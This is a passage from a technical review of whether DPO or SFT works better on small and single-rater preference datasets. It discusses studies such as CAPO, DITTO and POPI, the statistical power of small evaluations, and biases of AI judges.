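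One physician on the research team decided who should answer each patient's message and how urgent it was. The same physician labelled the 200 test messages, so the scores measure how well each model predicts this person's decisions on new messages. This is the closest we have to a test of both methods on one rater's preferences, and DPO helped in three of the four comparisons. But the physician followed written criteria, and the team dropped messages that were ambiguous or needed no reply, which probably made the labels more consistent than most people's preferences would be. With no second rater, we also can't tell whether the gain would carry over to another physician's decisions.

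Savage and colleagues did not include a model that received more SFT in place of DPO. They ran SFT until the error on held-out data levelled off, which makes it less likely that more of the same SFT would have matched DPO but doesn't rule it out.

Olmo 3 includes that control. Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Further SFT on the larger model's answers made Olmo worse, since earlier SFT had already given it most of what it could gain by imitation, but DPO on the pairs still improved it. This approach is called delta learning because the useful information lies in the difference between the two answers. It assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it doesn't need a rater to compare them.

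*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result. Seven experts spent about a year writing and checking answers that follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. They produced about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs. The team added this data to an existing training pipeline for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and three senior experts then compared the resulting models blind on 150 new prompts.

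The experts preferred the model trained on the demonstrations in 51.3% of judgements and the original in 14.4%, even though the new examples were only about 0.1% of the SFT data. The remaining judgements were ties or cases where both answers failed. Adding the preference pairs as well gave 28.0% against 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

This is weak evidence against DPO, because every model in the study went through it. The pipeline already contained about 190,000 general preference pairs, so the experiment tested the effect of adding 5,400 more pairs about one subject. An expert had written the chosen answer in 91% of the new pairs, so they mostly repeated the kind of answer the model had just learned from the demonstrations. The experiment does show that, in this pipeline, rejected answers added much less than good demonstrations had. That may be the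 more useful finding for someone deciding how to spend an expert's time.

DPO did worse in *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026), a study of audio descriptions, which tell blind and low-vision students what is on screen during a lecture. The team first used SFT to train seven open models on descriptions written by frontier models, then ran DPO on nine of the resulting versions with 3,052 preference pairs. An AI judge that watched the video ranked some of the pairs. In the others, the two descriptions had the same factual content, but one broke a rule from the team's accessibility standard.

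After DPO, all nine versions scored lower on the rules that a program can check. Their descriptions also overlapped less with the reference descriptions, although this measure favours SFT because the same frontier models wrote the references and the SFT training data. Scores from AI judges mostly rose. An AI judge scored only one model against the full standard, and that model's average rose from 5.37 to 6.32 out of 10. But when two other AI judges compared this model's answers from before and after DPO, neither found a clear winner.

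The study's four blind and low-vision raters compared a separate set of descriptions and never heard the SFT and DPO models side by side, but their verdicts still cast doubt on the higher AI score. Where two descriptions differed in length, the AI judge agreed with only 16.5% of the raters' decided verdicts, because the raters usually preferred the longer description and the standard favours the shorter one. Psychias and Gao also suspect that inconsistent training data contributed to the poor result, since the judge that ordered the natural pairs reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the descriptions swapped places.

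Feng and Yang also tried DPO after SFT on a writing task, in which GPT-2 continued Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. Shakespeare's own continuation was the chosen answer and one of the model's attempts was the rejected answer. DPO improved the overlap with Shakespeare's text by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale with 97 pairs, and by 0.28 points with 65 pairs from unseen sonnets. Repeated sampling from the SFT model alone gave a standard deviation of 0.28, so either gain could be due to chance. The team then used up to five rejected answers for each of the 65 prompts, which gave 325 pairs. Training on these never improved on the SFT model, so the extra rejected answers did not make up for the small number of prompts.

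### Dividing a fixed budget

A rater's limited time can go to writing demonstrations for SFT or to comparing answers for preference training. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra et al., 2025) studied how to divide it on four tasks with several model sizes. With fewer than 1,000 annotated examples in total, using the whole budget for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture did better, and the best share for preference data often grew with the budget. Skipping SFT worked badly on tasks such as mathematics, because the starting model had not learned to write out its reasoning step by step. Putting less than 10% of the budget into SFT first fixed this.

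Song and colleagues seem to have found the opposite at small scales. In their tests, DPO on 3,000 examples scored 60.4, while SFT on 40,000 scored 59.5. The different starting models explain at least part of the conflict. Song and colleagues used a model that had already trained on 3.2 million examples of image-and-text tasks, so it could already answer questions. Raghavendra and colleagues started from a base model, which still had to learn this.

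The choice for one rater therefore depends heavily on the starting model. If it doesn't yet produce the right kind of answer, the first few hundred examples are probably most useful as demonstrations. Most people now start with a model that already follows instructions, so comparisons become useful much sooner. However, neither study used just one person's preferences.

### What the rejected answer adds

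Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO teaches a deeper understanding by contrasting the chosen answers with wrong ones. They measured only task performance, so this account of what happens inside the models is speculation. A simpler hypothesis, which is easier to test, is that DPO should beat SFT when the rejected answer contains information that the chosen answer lacks, and should make little difference otherwise.

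Several of the results fit this explanation. In the paraphrase task, the rejected label added nothing, and DPO and SFT tied. When Pan and colleagues used random samples from the model as rejected answers, the updates away from those samples cancelled out, and DPO again scored about the same as SFT. Zhou and colleagues instead used the worst of several samples. The worst answers have faults in common, so the updates away from them don't cancel, and training moves the model away from those faults. This is probably why DPO did so much better than SFT in that study, even though the models could already write the chosen answers.

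Two results don't fit this explanation. One is from the clinical study, where every message went either to a physician or to a medical assistant, so the correct label again implied the wrong one. Yet DPO raised Llama's F1 from 0.58 after SFT to 0.74. SFT had barely improved on the untrained model's 0.55, so it may have failed to teach the task, and DPO may simply have trained the model more effectively. That would be a practical reason to use DPO, but the gain would not come from extra information in the rejected answers.

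With the audio descriptions, the models followed the checkable rules less well after DPO, even though many of the pairs isolated a single broken rule, which should help. Such pairs made up fewer than a third of the total before the team set some aside for validation, so the AI judge's preferences on the other pairs may have outweighed them. Informative rejected answers therefore seem to help in some cases, but they are neither always needed nor enough on their own.

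Pan and colleagues argue instead that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. In the dataset shown in the table, when they kept the worst answers as the rejected ones and improved the chosen answers from low quality to the best, the conversation score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best answers as the chosen ones and varied the rejected answers, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

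They then tested the quality of the chosen answers separately from the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 or 8.7 points to the conversation score. A wider gap with identical chosen answers added only 0.8 or 1.4. The two changes differed in size, but the conclusion holds after adjusting for this. For each point on the reward model's scale, better chosen answers raised the conversation score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, and a wider gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9.

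The theory behind this starts from a formula for the model that DPO would reach with unlimited training. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by

(how often the answer is chosen / how often it is rejected)^(1/β).

Chosen and rejected answers have equal weight in this ratio. But if an answer is almost never chosen, the ratio is already close to zero, and rejecting it more often changes very little. Terrible rejected answers are mostly of this kind. They teach the model to avoid things that it was unlikely to write anyway. (Pan and colleagues also have a theorem in which answers outside the data keep the same probability during training. The displacement experiments described earlier show that real models don't behave like this.)

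These experiments show that it matters little how bad the rejected answer is, provided it is clearly worse than the chosen one, but they don't show that the rejected answer is unnecessary. DPO with the best and worst answers beat SFT on the best answers alone in every column of the table. Even DPO with a low-quality answer as the chosen one and the worst answer as the rejected one doubled the starting model's conversation score. Pan and colleagues did not test SFT on the same low-quality answers, so we don't know how much of this gain came from the contrast between the two answers.

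Their findings are also compatible with those from Olmo 3. The best answers in the table were far better than the starting model's own, as the jump from 12.7 to 35.8 with SFT alone shows. The model had plenty to gain from imitation, so the quality of the imitated answers mattered most. Olmo had little left to gain from imitation, and only the contrast between chosen and rejected answers helped. Chosen answers probably matter most when they are well above the model's current level, and rejected answers become more important as the model approaches that level.

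When a rater picks between two answers from the same model, the preferred answer is one the model could already give, so SFT on it should usually teach little. Most of what the rater contributes is the contrast between the two answers, which would favour DPO for this kind of single-rater data. If the rater can instead write or find much better answers, SFT should produce most of the improvement. Both conclusions are inferences from studies that used answer keys, reward models and AI judges, and a person's verdicts may be much noisier.

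### Why small studies often cannot decide

Many of these comparisons rely on about 150 test prompts, which is too few to detect a modest difference. Suppose two models are equally good and a judge picks a winner in 150 independent comparisons. The standard error of a 50% win rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) = 0.041,

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, or about 8 percentage points. Any observed win rate between 42% and 58% is therefore compatible with no difference at all. If one model would really win 55% of the time, a study of this size has only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 800 decided comparisons.

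When Sencar and colleagues tested the effect of adding preference pairs, just over half of the 450 judgements were ties or cases where both answers failed, which left only 220 that favoured one model. Of these, 126 favoured the model with the extra pairs, a win rate of 57%. If these judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 64%, and the result would be significant. But three experts had judged the same 150 pairs of answers, so the judgements weren't independent. Sencar and colleagues correctly took a majority vote on each prompt, which gave p = 0.166.

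The experts also agreed very little on this comparison: their agreement was 0.036, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models may have been so alike that the choice was close to random, or the experts may have had real but different preferences. No expert judged the same answers twice, so the data can't separate these explanations.

The audio-description study has wider intervals still. The interval for the SFT model's win rate over the DPO model is 39% to 71% with one AI judge and 47% to 78% with the other. They extend about 16 points either way, twice as far as in the simple calculation, because the judges left some moments undecided and Psychias and Gao allowed for similarities between moments from the same lecture. The results rule out a large win for DPO but not for SFT, so they don't show that the two models are equally good.

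Large effects are visible even in small samples. Excluding ties, 78% of the judgements on Sencar and colleagues' demonstrations favoured the new model, far outside the range expected by chance. But the difference between DPO and SFT on the same data is often only a few points. To measure a 55% win rate reliably, a single rater would need nearly 800 comparisons between the finished models, excluding ties. At one minute each, these would take about 13 hours, not counting the time spent on ties or on producing the training data.

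## Training on one rater's preferences

No study has trained models with both SFT and DPO on several raters' verdicts separately. The two closest studies trained separate models for individual people and compared SFT with a method built on DPO. But the people wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two, and the researchers made preference pairs from those answers. Other work pools several people's verdicts or gives one shared model a few examples from each user.

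### The case for one rater and the case against

The argument for using a single rater is that every label follows the same standard, so the comparisons don't cancel one another out. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter of two answers 90% of the time. About a dozen comparisons give at least an 80% chance of distinguishing this preference from random choice. Suppose instead that the labels come from a pool in which 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, all with the same 90% consistency. Short answers then win 66% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and it takes about 75 comparisons to have the same chance of detecting the preference. If the pool is evenly split, short answers win half the time, and no number of comparisons will show a preference, even though every rater has one.

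Opposing verdicts affect DPO much as they affect a significance test. A pair in which the short answer won pushes the model towards short answers, and a pair in which it lost pushes the model back. Using one rater is an advantage only if the finished model is for that rater or for people with similar tastes. The advantage also depends on the rater's consistency, since someone who picks the short answer only 66% of the time is no more informative about length than the mixed pool.

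The first drawback of relying on one rater is having less data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated 400 users who each gave between 30 and 50 comparisons, and pooled about 20,000 of these for DPO. One person making a comparison every minute would need more than 300 hours to produce that many.

The model can also learn a rater's quirks as if they were quality. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for rater bias, found that ordinary DPO picked up the bias in every setting and model it tested. With several raters, one's fondness for bullet points may offset another's dislike of them, but a single rater's fondness appears in pair after pair, and the data give no way to separate it from the rater's view of the content. Learning such a quirk is a fault only if the rater would choose differently after reading more carefully. DPO with a small β can also exaggerate a quirk that SFT on chosen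 answers would only copy, as in the two-answer example.

Mistakes are also harder to detect with only one rater. If that person judges each pair only once, there are no disagreements to show which pairs need a second look, and a mistaken choice looks the same as a real preference.

### One model per annotator

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate individual annotators on two tasks, with four annotators on each. In the first task, annotators decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a short explanation. In the second, annotators scored how closely two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5, and explained the score.

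On the first task, chance-corrected agreement between pairs of annotators was only 0.31 to 0.41. The annotators also had different writing habits. A classifier correctly identified which of the four was the author 57% of the time from one explanation, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Their writing habits were therefore stable, but the classifier didn't test whether an annotator would label the same item the same way twice.

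Training had two stages. In the first, the team ran SFT separately for each annotator on 251 to 300 of that person's labels and explanations. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original model unchanged. In the second stage, they froze a copy of the result as the reference model and continued training with the DPO loss at β = 0.1. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was the target annotator's response to an item, and the rejected answer was another annotator's response to the same item. Each annotator had 425 pairs on the first task and 369 on the second. The team calls this cross-annotator preference optimisation, or CAPO.

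CAPO pairs answers from two annotators who gave the same label, or scores no more than one point apart, so neither answer is wrong and the model had to learn mainly from their explanations. In one example, the first statement calls a man "a bad lot" and the second calls him dishonest. The target annotator explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest. After SFT, the model wrote that the man could be dishonest but could also be good, which misses the annotator's point. After CAPO, it wrote that he was a bad lot but could be honest or dishonest.

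The table gives scores before training, after SFT and after CAPO. The judge, another language model, compared each output with the four annotators' own responses to the same item and picked the most similar response, so chance is 25%. The classifier took 20 outputs at a time, and its column gives the average probability it assigned to the right annotator.

| Task and model | Same label or score as the annotator | Judge picks the right annotator | Classifier's confidence in the right annotator |
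|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3 4B | 47.2%, 63.8%, 62.7% | 23.7%, 30.0%, 32.8% | 23.9%, 84.5%, 86.7% |
| Inference, Llama 3.2 3B | 31.5%, 51.2%, 51.2% | 26.5%, 28.2%, 29.7% | 25.8%, 90.9%, 92.4% |
| Paraphrase, Qwen3 4B | 29.2%, 45.0%, 45.5% | 23.7%, 51.2%, 56.0% | 24.8%, 92.9%, 96.4% |
| Paraphrase, Llama 3.2 3B | 20.7%, 45.0%, 46.0% | 23.0%, 51.2%, 53.0% | 25.5%, 96.3%, 98.5% |

SFT produced most of the improvement, raising the classifier's confidence by 61 to 71 percentage points, while CAPO added another 1.5 to 3.5. CAPO hardly changed how often the model gave the annotator's own label or score, which is unsurprising because the two answers in each pair had the same label or nearly the same score. It raised the judge's accuracy in every row, but the smallest gain was six outputs out of 400. An imitation score based on the classifier improved significantly on paraphrases with both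 models (p = 0.017 and p = 0.024). On the inference task, the gains were smaller and the evidence for them was weaker. Two people who compared 50 sets of outputs from the inference task both ranked CAPO first, SFT second and prompting last.

These results show that a DPO stage can improve a model's imitation of one person after SFT on that person's work. No version received more SFT in place of the DPO stage, so more SFT might also have improved the imitation. The team also used a similar classifier to choose which version of each CAPO model to keep, so the judge's column is probably the fairer test.

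CAPO also needs more than one rater, because the rejected answers come from other people. If a model learns to avoid good explanations because someone else wrote them, it may exaggerate whatever is distinctive about its target. When the team dropped the requirement for similar labels or scores, some models became more recognisable than the annotators. The Llama model for paraphrases became closer to a caricature of its annotator and worse at predicting their decisions: the share of scores that matched the annotator's fell from 46.0% to 41.5%, below the 45.0% from SFT alone. Chen, Hong and colleagues warn against reading greater recognisability as more authentic imitation.

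### Treating one person's writing as preferred

An earlier method, DITTO, needs only one person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduced it for users who can supply a few examples of what they want but don't want to judge thousands of pairs. DITTO starts with SFT on the examples. It then samples answers from the model and pairs them with the user's examples, treating the examples as preferred, so the user doesn't have to compare answers. It trains on these pairs with DPO and samples new answers as the model changes.

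In a user study, participants specified four email-writing tasks, such as asking an advisor for feedback, and supplied demonstrations. They then compared answers from five methods on two tasks held back for testing. DITTO had a win rate of 68.8%, against 55.5% for SFT on the demonstrations and 51.6% for a model given the demonstrations in its prompt. A model prompted with instructions that participants wrote and revised themselves did slightly worse, at 46.9%. A model given no information about the participant had a win rate of 27.3%.

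This is the most direct evidence that a DPO-style method can beat SFT on one person's data when that person judges the results. The rates seem to average each method's results against the other four, so DITTO's 13-point lead over SFT isn't a head-to-head margin. The test also covered only one kind of writing. Outside the user study, DITTO's lead over a GPT model with examples in its prompt was not significant on one of the existing collections of authors' writing.

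DITTO's lead over SFT looks larger than CAPO's, although the measures are too different for a proper comparison. The choice of rejected answers may explain part of the difference. In DITTO these are the model's own attempts, which show how it currently falls short of the person's writing, while in CAPO they are another person's good answers, which may have little wrong with them. Using the model's own attempts doesn't always help, though. Feng and Yang built their sonnet pairs in much the same way and gained almost nothing over SFT, perhaps because GPT-2 was too weak to benefit.

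### Preferences from teaching assistants

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, collected preferences from teaching assistants during their normal work on a university probability course. The teaching assistants saw two suggested comments on each student's answer, one from the team's 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one from GPT-4o. They could send one unchanged, edit it or write their own. After each assignment, the team used these choices to train the Llama model with DPO for the next assignment.

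The course ran twice, with 15 assistants and then 13. But each problem had a single grader and each assignment had two to four problems, which implies that the preferences pooled for any one round of training came from at most four people. A round produced 1,408 pairs on average, or roughly 350 to 700 per grader.

Unlike an ordinary preference pair, this design could record that neither suggestion was good enough. When an assistant edited a suggestion or wrote a new comment, that text became the chosen response in two pairs, each with one of the suggestions as the rejected response. Picking a suggestion unchanged produced only one pair. In the four rounds without technical problems, assistants wrote their own comments for between 49% and 71% of answers, so a person had written the chosen response in roughly two-thirds or more of the pairs. The training data therefore resembled DITTO's more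 than the description "DPO on preferences" suggests.

Ten current or former course staff then judged comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO model to GPT-4o in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 40.2% (p = 0.007), and found neither suitable in the rest. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful than the SFT model's (3.13 versus 2.82 out of 5).

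That last difference is weak evidence for DPO as a method. The team trained the SFT model on comments from past versions of the course and the DPO model on later choices by assistants, so the models differed in data as well as method. The evaluators also never compared the two models side by side. The result suggests that a model can learn from a few people and please others, but all these people had worked on the same course and probably shared ideas about what makes a good comment.

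Results during the course were less steady. In the first round, assistants chose the SFT model's comments 12.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 16.3%. After DPO, the model led GPT-4o by 8.6 percentage points in the second round, 1.5 in the third and 13.7 in the fifth. Software and data issues affected the fourth round. Woodrow and colleagues point out that both the problems and the graders changed between rounds, so these results could reflect either a better model or an assistant who happened to like its style.

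An AI critic gave the DPO model's comments a higher overall score than the teaching assistants' own, 0.724 against 0.682. The assistants evidently disagreed, since they still most often chose to write their own comments. When a model is meant to serve particular people, their choices are a better guide than the critic's score.

### A separate model or a shared one

CAPO and DITTO change a model's weights for one person. The alternative is conditioning, in which all users share the same weights and the prompt includes information about the current user. This can be as simple as pasting in that user's past comparisons.

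In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to turn a user's preference pairs into a short written summary. A second model then answered with that summary in its prompt. All users shared the same two models. The first model learned by reinforcement learning, earning more reward when its summary helped the second model tell the user's preferred answer from the rejected one. The second model could be left unchanged or trained with DPO on many users' preferences.

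The table gives win rates on three tasks against the same model given no information about the user. GPT-4o judged the answers using a description of the user that the models had not seen. Each user supplied four pairs for the first two tasks and eight for role-play. Most of the 95% intervals extend 4 to 5 points either way.

| Task | User's pairs in the prompt | Summary in the prompt | User's pairs, with DPO | Summary, with DPO |
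|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining science at the right level | 49.3% | 63.8% | 56.1% | 64.0% |
| Writing reviews | 53.5% | 81.0% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
| Role-play | 35.3% | 55.4% | 38.7% | 70.1% |

Adding the user's preference pairs to the prompt barely helped on the first two tasks and hurt results on the third. The pairs took up about 3,000 tokens, and much of that text was about unrelated subjects. The summaries were 53 to 321 tokens long and generally worked much better, although using the pairs with DPO did about as well on reviews.

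*POPI* used only four comparisons per person, but its shared models had already trained on 20,000 other users for each task. Four comparisons have only 16 possible patterns of answers. That can be enough to place someone at one of the five educational levels in the science task, once the models have learned what distinguishes the levels, but it can't describe a taste unlike any in their training data. The summaries transferred worst to other models in the role-play task, where the users were more complex and their pairs covered many subjects. So *POPI* doesn't show that four pairs would be enough to train a model's weights on one person.

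A shared model can also fail to distinguish between annotators. Chen, Hong and colleagues tried SFT with a single adapter for all four annotators, identifying each only by a number in the prompt. The shared adapter had about four times as much training data as each separate adapter. On the inference task, the classifier's confidence in the right annotator was 31% with Qwen3 and 26% with Llama, compared with 85% and 91% for separate adapters. The annotator number seems to have had little effect, and the model learned something like an average annotator.

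The extra data didn't reliably improve the decisions either. On the inference task, the shared adapter matched the annotator's label about as often as separate adapters did with Qwen3, and more often with Llama (57.5% against 51.2%). On paraphrases, it did slightly worse with Qwen3 and much worse with Llama (38.5% against 45.0%). These are among the few results that compare one person's data with several people's on the same test. They cover only SFT, but they suggest that a few hundred examples from the right person can be more useful than four times as many from a group.

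Conditioning competes better with training when the model is large. With 50 of an annotator's examples and a written profile in its prompt, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched the annotator's label on 65.5% of inference items, compared with 62.7% for the 4-billion-parameter CAPO model. However, the judge correctly identified the annotator 28.3% of the time for the Qwen3 model and 32.8% for CAPO. Training may therefore be unnecessary if the model mainly needs to reach the same decisions as the annotator. It has a clearer advantage when the model should also explain things as that person would.

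*POPI* describes fine-tuning a separate model for every user as computationally infeasible. That is reasonable for a service with millions of users, but much less so for one person or a small team. In the CAPO experiments, SFT took an average of 30 minutes per setting and the second stage 50 minutes, both on a single data-centre GPU. The rater's time is likely to be a larger expense than the training.

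### How many comparisons one person must give

No study seems to have used DPO to train a model on increasingly large samples from one person, so nobody has measured where the gains begin or level off. The closest figures come from different kinds of data. DPO-style training helped with a few demonstrations in DITTO, around 400 pairs per annotator in CAPO, and the physician's 1,300 messages in the clinical study, but it did not help with the 65 to 325 sonnet pairs.

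The number of comparisons needed should depend on how much of the rater's behaviour the model has to learn. A strong preference about a single trait shows up within a dozen comparisons, as in the example about short answers. But two real answers differ in many ways, and each difference may affect the choice only slightly. If a friendlier tone raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 comparisons to detect the effect. A few hundred comparisons therefore seem a plausible minimum for teaching a model several of one person's preferences, although this is only an estimate from the statistics.

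Studies that vary the amount of preference data use far more than one person could produce. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, combined three public datasets and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on between 20% and 100% of the 67,248 pairs. They repeated each size three times with different random samples. More data generally helped, but the average gain dipped at 60% before recovering, and one of the three series differed noticeably from the others. The benchmark has only 80 questions, so some of this variation is probably noise. Even so, if results vary this much with more than 13,000 pairs, a model trained on one person's few hundred could easily turn out better or worse by chance.

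Mixing datasets may have mattered more than the number of pairs. Averaged over all sample sizes, the model trained on the combined data won against its starting version 15.4 percentage points more often than it lost. The largest of the three datasets supplied three-quarters of the pairs, but training on it alone gave a lead of only 7.6 points. Bernardelle and Demartini credit the diversity of the combined data. One rater can get some of that diversity by judging varied prompts, which may be a better use of time than judging many similar ones.

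A rater can also save effort by choosing which answers to compare. Generating answers takes much less effort than having people judge them. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, so 100 prompts make 2,800. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes a method that picks pairs before the rater has judged any, choosing those that should most improve the model trained with DPO. In tests on film reviews and a public dataset of human preferences, the method needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

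DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, so a verdict on nearly identical answers teaches the model very little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a verdict is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.09 when the rater would pick the same answer nine times in ten. In theory, the most useful pairs therefore contain very different answers that the rater is about equally likely to choose.

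That advice could backfire with a careless rater, because a lapse of attention is most likely to decide the verdict when two answers are close in quality. DPO also did worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments when the rejected answers were nearly as good as the chosen ones, which is another reason for caution. However, the theory of Han and colleagues assumes that all the verdicts come from one underlying set of rewards, which describes a single consistent rater better than a crowd.

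## How the choice of rater changes the result

People who train a model on their own preferences usually judge the result by those preferences too. But other people who use the model may not see the same improvement. A table separates the two roles, with a row for each rater who supplies training preferences and a column for each rater who judges the finished models.

Suppose the reference model writes answers of medium warmth and length. Maria and Tom both like warm answers, but Maria wants them short and Tom wants them long. An AI judge favours long answers regardless of warmth. In Bradley–Terry terms, warmth adds 0.4 to an answer's reward for both Maria and Tom. The length each prefers adds 0.6, and the opposite length subtracts 0.6. For the AI judge, being long adds 1 and being short subtracts 1. If a separate model learns each rater's tastes perfectly, the models' win rates against the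 reference model are as follows.

| Trained on the preferences of | Judged by Maria | Judged by Tom | Judged by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 73% | 45% | 27% |
| Tom | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| The AI judge | 35% | 65% | 73% |

Every model wins 73% of the time when the same rater trains and judges it. Tom likes the warmth of Maria's model, but its short answers matter more to him, so he prefers the reference model. The AI judge rates Tom's model no higher than its own, even though both people prefer Tom's.

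High agreement between raters before training doesn't guarantee that a model trained on one rater's preferences will improve when another rater judges it. Two raters, Maria and Tom, may agree on most pairs in a dataset because one answer in each pair is plainly bad. If the starting model rarely writes such answers, training will mainly change the qualities Maria and Tom disagree about.

No published study seems to have filled in such a table for individual people. The CAPO experiments tested how closely each model imitated its annotator, not which models the annotators liked. Other studies cover parts of the table, often with groups instead of individuals or an AI model as the only judge.

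### Training on different social groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models with DPO on feedback from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. A model without safety training wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. At least two people rated every answer, and in about 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating.

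Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, and 44% higher among Black than White participants. (Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers "18% less toxic", but these are ratios of odds, not differences in average ratings.)

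The team then compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated the training on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Participants had rated answers one at a time, so the team built the preference pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as chosen. Each person saw only five randomly drawn answers, so most pairs probably combined ratings from two different people.

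GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The table compares the effect of choosing a different group of raters with the effects of several technical choices, averaged over the seven models. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above their average.

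| Choice | Quality scored | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Every rating or unanimous ratings only | Toxicity | 0.203 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
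| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness. All three differences were statistically significant. Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of group. That is true for toxicity, where training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242 and choosing women's ratings over men's changed it by 0.035. For emotional awareness, training on everyone's ratings added 0.083, so the 0.049 difference between liberals and conservatives is large by comparison.

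Using only unanimous ratings instead of every rating also reduces the amount of data, since people agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers. But the amount of data doesn't explain every difference in the results. Averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote both leave one rating per answer, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and voting by only 0.158. Using just the first person's rating of each answer reduced it by 0.146, almost as much as voting. These first ratings aren't single-rater data, because a different person could come first for each answer.

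The study's main weakness is that GPT-4o mini was the only judge of the models, although they were trained on different groups' ratings. Two human experts scored 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but they could not represent six social groups. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, so they may have recognised it in answers that GPT-4o mini would score as 0. They might even prefer the model trained on their own ratings, although it scored lower. Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, which is correct only by GPT-4o mini's standard.

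Raters within each group also disagreed with one another, with chance-corrected agreement on toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44. Two individuals could therefore differ much more than the average man and woman do, and models trained on their preferences might differ more too. Some of that extra difference would be due to chance, because one person's data would be noisier than a group's.

### Human and AI raters

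An AI judge used as the only rater doesn't tire, but collecting more of its labels won't average out its biases. If the same judge then scores the trained model, those scores can't show whether people would also see an improvement.

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, compared human preferences with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They used Zephyr-7B as the SFT model and trained it with DPO and IPO on a dataset that had both kinds of label. GPT-4 then scored the models on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10. The SFT model scored 6.753.

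| Further training | GPT-4 Turbo's preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all the data | 6.994 | 6.722 |
| DPO, half the data | 6.878 | 6.897 |
| IPO, all the data | 5.125 | 5.484 |
| DPO, all the data, after tuning β | not tested | 7.184 |

With all the data and the default β, DPO improved the model's MT-Bench score when it used GPT-4 Turbo's preferences but not when it used people's. Devanathan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4, the judge, favoured the model trained on preferences like its own. So they asked three in-house annotators to compare the two DPO models' answers to 160 prompts without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the annotators preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences for 63 prompts and the model trained on people's preferences for 46, with 51 ties. Devanathan and colleagues took this as support for the MT-Bench result.

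The evidence is weak, because if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in eight. The order in the table also changes with the settings. With half the data, the version trained on human preferences was slightly ahead, and after tuning β it beat every version trained on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. The team didn't tune β for GPT-4 Turbo's data, so the two best scores aren't comparable.

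Another result casts doubt on whether the scores measured the quality of the preferences at all. The team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of GPT-4 Turbo's pairs, so the labels no longer carried any information about which answers it preferred. The DPO model's score still rose to 7.081. Since the test didn't distinguish GPT-4 Turbo's labels from random ones, it can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo's labels are better than people's.

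Later work supports the suspicion that AI judges can be biased in this way, but suggests that DPO is less exposed to the problem than SFT. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much AI judges favour models trained on data from an AI model related to the judge. The average favouritism score was 23.6% after SFT and 5.2% after DPO. The paper attributes the gap to a lower risk of memorisation in pairwise training. In SFT, the model trains directly on the related model's answers, so it can pick up their phrasing and style. In the DPO runs, the related model only chose between two sampled answers.

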